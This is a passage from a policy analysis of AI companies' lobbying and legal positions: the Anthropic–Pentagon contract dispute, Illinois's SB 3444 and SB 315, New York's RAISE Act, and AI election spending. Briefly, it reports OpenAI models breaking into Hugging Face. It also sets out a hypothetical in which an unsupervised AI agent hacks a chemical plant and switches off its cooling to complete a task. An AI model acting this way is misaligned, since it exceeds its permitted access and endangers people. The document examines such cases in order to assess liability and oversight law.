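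A company that cites competition with China to support a proposal should therefore explain how the proposal would affect that competition. The explanation is fairly clear for chip controls, since fewer chips mean less training. It is weak for overriding state laws, because publishing a safety plan hardly slows an American developer.

Some critics object to describing AI development as a race. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned that this description could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation between countries harder. As the race models described earlier suggest, each side may hold back only if it expects the other to. An American executive who tells Congress that China is racing also signals to Chinese officials that America is racing. Both governments then have more reason to rush, which makes a race more likely.

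The usual reply is that China was investing heavily in AI and chips before American companies began talking this way, and would continue if they stopped. Supporters of controls add that a lead can make it easier to be careful. American developers with a twelve-month lead can spend six months on extra safety work and still be ahead, but they can't do that with a two-month lead.

This reply works only if the leading companies use some of their lead to work on safety. Chip controls could also make it harder for the United States and China to reach an agreement. Chow reported in July that Beijing had denounced the three measures then in the Senate's defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The critics are probably right that talk of a race does some harm, but China's AI programme is unlikely to depend much on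 what American executives say.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

The US military began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these terms, and the dates below, from a later court opinion.

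In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Amodei refused on 26 February.

Amodei's objections were narrower than a general refusal to help the military. The ban on surveillance protected only Americans. Anthropic argued that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and said it had offered to work with the department to make these weapons more reliable.

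The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute still matters because "lawful" covers a lot. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A person could never read millions of such records, but an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic's ban was meant to prevent this kind of profiling, which a promise to obey the law would still allow.

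On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. Anthropic said no American company had received it before. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and on 6 March ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

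### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement respected similar limits and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI published only extracts from the contract.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | National security use, with two bans | All lawful purposes |
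| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human in control |
| Source of the limits | The company's contract | Mostly existing law and policy |

OpenAI added the explicit wording on surveillance a few days later, after heavy criticism, and Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The weapons clause is weaker than the surveillance clause because it forbids only what the Pentagon's own rules already forbid. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its rules later. As further safeguards, OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own filters on them and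 involves staff with security clearances.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that a company with a contract and its own filters can prevent more misuse than one the Pentagon has banned. But it also won business that a competitor had just refused, so the agreement is not evidence that OpenAI would give up revenue for safety. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

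### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August. She found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the government had banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", and calls the evidence offered to justify this "slim". She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

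The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, he had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

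Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it may not punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

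The administration is divided. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in September despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was a small loss. If the $200 million covered two years, it was worth $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in yearly revenue that Anthropic said in February 2026 it was on course to earn.

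The designation put much more revenue at risk, because other customers might leave too. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A loss of $1 billion would have been about 7% of Anthropic's revenue. The judges who declined to suspend the designation in April called the financial risk "relatively contained".

On 5 March, Amodei (2026) assured Anthropic's customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Six days later, the company's lawyers told the court about the possible cancellations. Both statements can be true, since a nervous customer may leave even if the rule doesn't apply to it. But neither is a neutral estimate of the damage, because Anthropic needed to reassure its customers and to show the judges serious harm.

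Public goodwill may have offset some of the loss, though outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic gained or lost money overall. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Replacing $100 million a year would take about 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month, which is plausible for an app that had suddenly become so popular. Replacing $1 billion would take more than four million, which is much less likely. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so its stand may have helped it recruit.

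Four trade associations also supported Anthropic in court. Two of them, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had opposed SB 53 unless California amended it. Their support is weak evidence of concern about safety, because any company that sells to the government has reason to fear punishment for refusing its terms.

### What a costly stand proves

Anthropic passes the cost test more clearly here than anywhere else in its political record, because a company that cared only about next year's revenue would probably have signed. Refusing lost Anthropic a contract and helped its competitors. Anthropic also knew the risk when it refused, since Amodei wrote in the refusal that the department had threatened to apply the label.

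Longer-term self-interest is harder to rule out. Anthropic sells itself to customers and employees as the careful AI company, and it might have refused partly because giving way on surveillance could have badly damaged that reputation. But it could not have known that the public or any court would take its side, so the gamble is still fairly good evidence that its leaders cared about the two limits. It is not evidence about their motives on chip exports, where the company risked much less.

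Being sincere also doesn't give a company the right to decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system the military depends on. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Someone who likes Anthropic's two bans might still object if a company forbade the military to use its model in defending an ally.

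Anthropic's defenders can answer that the Pentagon is free to buy from another company, and that a developer knows better than the military how often its model makes mistakes. The first argument holds as long as several companies offer comparable models. If only one did, its terms of use would work almost like a law that nobody had voted for. The second argument supports a limit on unreliable weapons much better than a limit on surveillance, because surveillance is a question of rights.

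Because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, one company's refusal also protects the public very little. The Pentagon had a replacement for Claude within hours, though the dispute probably helped produce the surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks Congress to write such limits into the same defence bill that contains the chip controls. Anthropic's lobbying reports don't show whether it has asked Congress to make its two bans law.

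## Illinois: the liability shield and the audit law

In April 2026, OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over the worst AI disasters, while Anthropic backed a rival bill. OpenAI then disavowed that protection and, a month after the split, joined Anthropic in supporting SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of large frontier developers.

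| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | Senator Bill Cunningham files SB 3444 |
| April | OpenAI backs SB 3444; Anthropic opposes it and backs SB 3261 |
| 13 May | Senators announce SB 315; that week OpenAI disavows the liability protection in SB 3444 and endorses SB 315 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 |
| 22 May | SB 3444 goes back to the Assignments Committee without a vote |
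| 27 May | The House passes SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 |
| 2 and 5 June | Two trade associations ask the governor for a veto |
| 6 July | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 |

### What SB 3444 would have done

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have shielded developers that met certain conditions from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to occur because someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

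To get the protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and it must have published a report on its safety tests at release. It could skip publishing these documents for a new model if it expected no material difference from a model it had already evaluated.

SB 3444 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with computing power that cost over $100 million, while California's SB 1047 required both. The broader definition would have extended the liability protection to more developers, whereas it makes a bill stricter if the bill imposes duties.

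A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked California's governor to accept almost the same two substitutes. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the sponsor of SB 3444 describing the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", and the resemblance supports that description. The bill was also drafted so loosely that, on a literal reading, either agreement would have counted as meeting every condition, including the one about recklessness, though a court might well have rejected that reading.

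Illinois would have received very little in exchange for the liability shield, because OpenAI could have gained that protection by publishing much the same documents that SB 53 already required in California. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible". An OpenAI spokesperson had defended it as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Fear of ruinous lawsuits could keep a useful model off the market, which is a reason to cap what a careless developer owes, but SB 3444 would have eliminated that liability entirely.

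### One accident under existing law and under the bill

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, and a customer tells it to fix a software fault and leaves it unsupervised. To finish the job, the agent breaks into the control system of a nearby chemical plant and switches off the cooling. The plant explodes, seriously injuring 150 people and destroying $400 million of property. If each injury costs $2 million, the total loss is $700 million. The developer didn't know the agent might do this because it had skipped a test that most of its competitors run.

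Under existing law, the victims would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that a reasonably careful developer would have run the test, and that skipping it led to the explosion. The developer could blame the customer or the plant. The victims might also argue that the model was a defective product, or that releasing it was so dangerous that even a careful developer should pay. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. Courts have decided few cases like this, so the victims might lose, but if they won, the developer could owe as much as $700 million.

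Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing if it had published its protocol and report and followed the protocol. The shield would apply because the accident injured more than 100 people, the model acted alone, and breaking into a computer system is a crime. The developer was also careless but not reckless, meaning roughly that it didn't knowingly ignore a serious risk. The victims could still sue the customer, but the customer might not have $700 million to pay them.

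The threshold of 100 victims produces an odd result.

| People seriously injured | Total loss | Most the developer could owe under existing law | Most it could owe under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $598 million | $598 million | $598 million |
| 150 | $700 million | $700 million | Nothing |

The bill would also have changed what a developer does before any accident. Suppose the missing test and the repair it leads to cost $2 million and would eliminate a 1% chance of the explosion that injures 150 people. The expected loss is 1% of $700 million, or $7 million. If the victims had a 40% chance of winning in court, the developer would expect to pay $2.8 million, so spending $2 million on the test and repair would be worthwhile. Under SB 3444 the developer would expect to pay nothing, and its only reasons to run the test would be conscience and reputation.

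SB 315 gives the victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't limit any right they already have. If the developer had promised in its safety framework to run the missing test, a published audit could help the victims prove that the developer was careless.

### Anthropic's opposition and OpenAI's retreat

In mid-April Anthropic said it opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told Munis that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That description slightly exaggerates the bill's protection, since the bill kept liability for intentional and reckless conduct. But the opposition fits Anthropic's position in 2024, when it asked California to build SB 1047 around liability for catastrophes.

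Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, a bill on public safety and child protection plans (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). It would have required large chatbot providers and developers of frontier models to publish and follow such plans. According to Munis, it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. A House bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, included third-party audits of large developers.

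In May Senator Mary Edly-Allen put forward SB 315, which Transformer describes as the successor to SB 3261. The new bill kept the focus on catastrophic risk and the audits but left out child protection. In the same week OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed that bill because it moved towards a national standard, and that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor.

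This explanation is hard to accept. Publishing a safety protocol was only a condition for getting the safe harbor, so without that clause SB 3444 would have required almost nothing of anyone. OpenAI may well have said nothing about the clause when it testified, but the bill it was supporting consisted mostly of that clause. A company can change its mind and still pass the consistency test if it admits the change. OpenAI instead described its earlier support in a way the bill's text doesn't support, so it does poorly on that test.

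### What SB 315 requires

Illinois SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Much of it follows SB 53.

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | A condition for protection from lawsuits | A duty from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | None | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
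| Penalties | None for having no plan | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Lawsuits by victims | Blocked for the largest disasters, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Same as under existing law |
| Other rules that count as compliance | The EU code, a federal testing agreement or a similar state law | Only federal rules with equivalent reporting and audits |

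Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The auditor must report any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

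An audit of this kind mainly checks whether a company does what it promised. A developer that promises only a few easy tests, and runs them, could pass. The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects, such as how the company secures its models and manages the risks of using them internally, but the company decides how demanding to be on each. Pritzker signed the law in the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrow, close to California's, and probably wouldn't have covered that break-in either.

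The clause on equivalent rules is much tighter than the one in SB 3444. A developer can follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules only if the state has designated it. To qualify, it must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. A voluntary promise to hire auditors, like those companies later made under a White House accord, would probably not be enough. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also violates Illinois law.

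No part of SB 315 has been tested in practice yet. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must begin filing disclosure statements with the state and protecting whistleblowers in January 2027, and the first audits are due in 2028.

### Who asked for changes or a veto

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. Anthropic also helped to shape it, as Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported. Senators adopted a set of amendments based on requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. The changes:

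- specified who may carry out an audit and what it must include;
- set rules to protect companies' confidential information;
- postponed the deadline from 2027 to 2028;
- added some requirements to the safety framework;
- made large developers file disclosure statements and pay fees;
- clarified that the bill created no new civil liability.

The postponement weakened the bill and the additions to the framework strengthened it. Schweikert doesn't say who asked for which change, so the amendment test gives no clear result for Anthropic. The company's endorsement is more informative, because it has now endorsed a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents after asking California in 2024 for 15 days instead of 72 hours.

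Google, Meta and xAI took no recorded position of their own on the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which Google and Meta belong, asked Pritzker to veto it, so both companies do poorly on the ally test, as they did on SB 53. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a "fierce tech lobby" against the law, with Anthropic and OpenAI as the exceptions.

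The trade associations focused on the audits. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) argued that nobody had yet established standards for auditing frontier AI, a way to license auditors or a body to oversee them. CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia had decided to do. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) asked the governor to veto the whole bill or strike the audit section.

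They had a point, because the law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained in committee that an early version would have let his next-door neighbour do the job. The amendments partly addressed this by requiring auditors to have demonstrated competence and access to technical experts. But few firms will train AI auditors before anyone has to hire one, so a fixed date for audits gives them a reason to start that a study with no such date would not. The delay to 2028 leaves them about a year and a half to prepare, which is short but not absurd.

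Some other objections were much weaker. Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that the bill banned models posing an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" without defining "unreasonable". The enacted law contains no such ban. Bos also warned that developers would leave Illinois, as OpenAI had warned about California, but moving wouldn't exempt a company that still offered its models in Illinois.

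Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told Schweikert that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few lawyers, but start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit. His stronger argument is that small companies that adapt very large models could count as frontier developers. However, these companies would have only the lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a model and reporting serious incidents.

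Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman fund Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, expressed support for SB 315 only after the bill had passed, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. By then, the support was of no use to the bill's sponsors. The delay doesn't count heavily against OpenAI, which had endorsed the bill two weeks earlier and says it doesn't control the group.

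### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI made two changes, and they probably have different causes. It dropped the liability protection, and it endorsed audits.

OpenAI's disavowal of the safe harbor is easy to explain. SB 3444 was failing, so the company gave up very little. Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times without a vote. A statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats shows that by mid-May even Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, was promoting the package of bills that included SB 315.

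Public criticism better explains why OpenAI openly disavowed the shield instead of quietly letting the bill die. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", and Niedermeyer used her testimony to respond to people who took OpenAI's support for the bill as an endorsement of the shield. The family of a school shooting victim was also suing OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the attacker. The bill would almost certainly not have covered that case, since it applied only to much larger disasters, but the lawsuit made it an awkward time to be seen asking for protection from liability.

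Neither cause explains why OpenAI accepted the audits. It could have dropped SB 3444 and asked Illinois to copy California's law, which would have suited its plan to get large states to pass matching laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Bordelon that he had expected the company to do that. Kudon complained that the audits broke the principle of three states following the same framework. OpenAI accepted that departure, which suggests it was doing more than repairing the damage from April.

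Competition with Anthropic may have contributed to OpenAI's shift. By May, Anthropic had opposed the shield for about a month and had supported the forerunner of SB 315, so OpenAI risked looking less careful than its rival. The timing fits this explanation, but no document or interview confirms it.

The evidence that public opinion mattered is somewhat better. That week, Transformer reported two new polls showing overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Bordelon that a government role "gives confidence to the public about the nature of this technology". He also thought the large Democratic states were certain to regulate AI, so the only open question was how. These remarks are still a company's account of its own motives, but they are less flattering than a claim to have acted purely for safety.

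OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it had also decided it could accept audits. It asked Congress to require them in June, and in July Lehane listed "independent, objective audits" among the core elements states should adopt. If OpenAI had endorsed audits only to escape criticism in Illinois, it would have had little reason to keep asking for them. Even in 2024, when it wrote a letter opposing a California bill that included audits, it didn't object to them. Audits also cost a company of OpenAI's size very little, so the endorsement is weak evidence that OpenAI sacrificed anything, though it is better evidence of a lasting change in policy.

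### Whether rivalry made the law stronger

SB 315 is stronger than the laws it copied because it requires audits. Campaigners had also sought audits in California and New York, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that they were dropped in both states. The most obvious difference in Illinois is that two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits publicly supported them.

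That support probably made the governor's decision easier. When CCIA and NetChoice told him that companies couldn't comply, he could point to two leading developers that expected to. Before either letter arrived, Pritzker had already said he would sign. When he signed, he accused many politicians in Washington of being "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. Part of the industry supported his own law, but that doesn't fit the definition of capture well, because the companies were supporting a stricter rule than other states had.

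It is less clear that the law would have failed without them. The House passed it 110 to 0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), and a bill with that much support can usually survive losing some. But some legislators may have voted for it because the industry was divided. The audit requirement was in the House bill before OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed, and Secure AI had supported the legislation from its first version, so the requirement didn't come from the companies' rivalry.

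Rivalry therefore seems to have affected OpenAI's position more than it affected the text of the law. At most, Anthropic's opposition helped to isolate SB 3444 and made it harder for OpenAI to stay out of the coalition behind SB 315. The final law also lacks the child protection rules in the bill Anthropic first backed. On the outcome test, both companies deserve some credit for helping to keep the audits in the law, but the campaigners and legislators who proposed them deserve more.

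The law may also have increased what Congress must offer in return for blocking state AI laws. In late May, Transformer reported that Representative Jay Obernolte was offering transparency rules, and argued that Congress would now have to offer audits as well. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft a week later, and it included audits. They had probably settled much of the text before Illinois voted, so the timing is weak evidence that the law influenced them, but campaigners could now reject a federal law weaker than the one in Illinois.

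Campaigners are already discussing what states could add, including accreditation for auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside testing of the models themselves. OpenAI may not support going that far. In July Lehane wrote that states should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts, which appears to rule out state testing of models.

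## Election spending and New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state Assembly, sponsored an AI safety bill in 2025 and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a political network that OpenAI's president helps to fund, spent about $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, spent more to support him. It is hard to tell how much of this money came from the AI companies themselves, because both networks have many other donors and one doesn't have to name most of its donors.

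### What the RAISE Act required

Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes, and both chambers passed it in June 2025. The version they passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It would have required them to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

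The bill also banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". (In Illinois, SB 3444 later used almost the same definition, with its threshold of 100 victims or $1 billion in damage, to decide which disasters developers would not have to pay for.)

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with nearly the exact text of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back in, and she signed the bill on 19 December. The legislature then passed the changes as a second bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

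The table compares the bill the legislature first passed with the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
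| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Company follows its own framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but for a narrower list of incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

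The 72-hour deadline and the new office were among the sponsors' successes, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul had wanted California's 15-day deadline. The law is still weaker than the original bill in most other respects. Legislators had already removed yearly audits and employee protections from an earlier draft.

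The new threshold matters most for start-ups with rich investors. A developer that spends $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have been subject to every duty in the original bill. Under the amended law, it has only lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a model and reporting serious incidents. City & State New York points out that the original threshold would also have covered foreign developers with low revenue, including Chinese ones.

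The original bill would arguably have required a developer to report an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because it counted a critical failure of a developer's controls as a reportable incident if the failure clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

### Who wanted a weaker law

Venture capital firms and trade associations led the campaign against the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator backed a push for a veto. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. Leading the Future ran a three-month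 campaign to change the bill and donated to Hochul's re-election, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York lobbying on the RAISE Act and similar bills. That doesn't show what they asked for, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association to which both belong, signed a joint letter opposing the bill, published in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The Business Software Alliance, which Microsoft helped create, also signed it. Meta belongs to the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that advertised against the bill, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Google and Meta therefore do poorly on the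 ally test here, as they did in California and Illinois.

New York offers unusually good evidence for the outcome test because the legislature passed the stronger text before Governor Kathy Hochul changed it. The business group Tech:NYC had said it wanted the RAISE Act to resemble California's law, and The American Prospect observed that Hochul's proposal made it do so. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway had recently held fundraisers for her. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes.

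Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for her. She may also have sincerely preferred laws that match across states.

Even so, corrosive capture explains the changes better than vague drafting does. A governor worried about vagueness could have defined "unreasonable risk" more precisely, but cutting the penalties by 90% didn't make the law any clearer. The revenue threshold also suits venture capital firms, whose start-ups often spend heavily before they earn much. The industry didn't get everything it wanted, since several groups had asked for a veto. OpenAI praised the amended version of New York's law in June 2026.

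### Who funds the two networks

Leading the Future is a super PAC that passes most of its money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its founders copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, and Leading the Future and Fairshake share a strategist, according to the campaign finance tracker Citation Needed. Fairshake spent $200 million in the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes this as the strategy AI companies are using.

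Leading the Future has received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to election filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The Brockmans' known share is $25 million, because Greg Brockman backed out of a second donation of the same size. The venture capital firm and its founders gave the other 80%, about $100 million. Calling the network "OpenAI's super PAC" is therefore misleading, although its donors include investors in OpenAI.

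Public First has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Two former members of Congress run it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million. $20 million of that came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, but Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

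| Donor | Whose money | Known amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Investors' | About $100 million | Leading the Future |
| OpenAI | Company | Says it has given nothing to super PACs | – |
| Anthropic | Company | $40 million | Public First Action, not for elections |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | $1 million | A Public First super PAC |
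| Meta | Company | $1.9 million spent by 22 June 2026 | Its own committees |
| Google, xAI | Company | None recorded | – |

The Campaign Legal Center lists OpenAI among the donors to the industry's political groups. OpenAI's own statement is that it has given nothing to any super PAC and doesn't direct Leading the Future. The filings support OpenAI on the money, because they show gifts from the Brockmans and not from the company. (OpenAI does sponsor a separate political committee in California on children's safety.)

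Meta funds its own committees, which focus on state legislatures. A tracker of campaign filings, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), counted $1.9 million in Meta spending by 22 June, compared with $26.3 million for Leading the Future and $18.9 million for Public First. But a few hundred thousand dollars can have much more influence in a state race than in a congressional one, and most binding US laws on frontier AI come from the states. Leading the Future also spends at state level, and sent $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

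### Whether Anthropic's gifts freed money for elections

Anthropic gave its $40 million on the condition that Public First Action not use it to influence any candidate's election. The group can meet that condition and still spend more on elections, because the gifts can cover other expenses and free up the rest of its money.

Suppose a group has $60 million that it may spend on anything, and it plans to spend $20 million on public education and $40 million on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education only, the group can use the gift for the planned education work and move its own $20 million to elections.

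| | Education | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $20 million | $40 million |
| With the gift, if the group moves its own money | $20 million | $60 million |
| With the gift, if it moves nothing | $40 million | $40 million |

In the second row, the company has in effect paid for $20 million of election work without breaking its own condition. If the group had planned no education work, it would have had no education money to move, and the condition would have worked fully.

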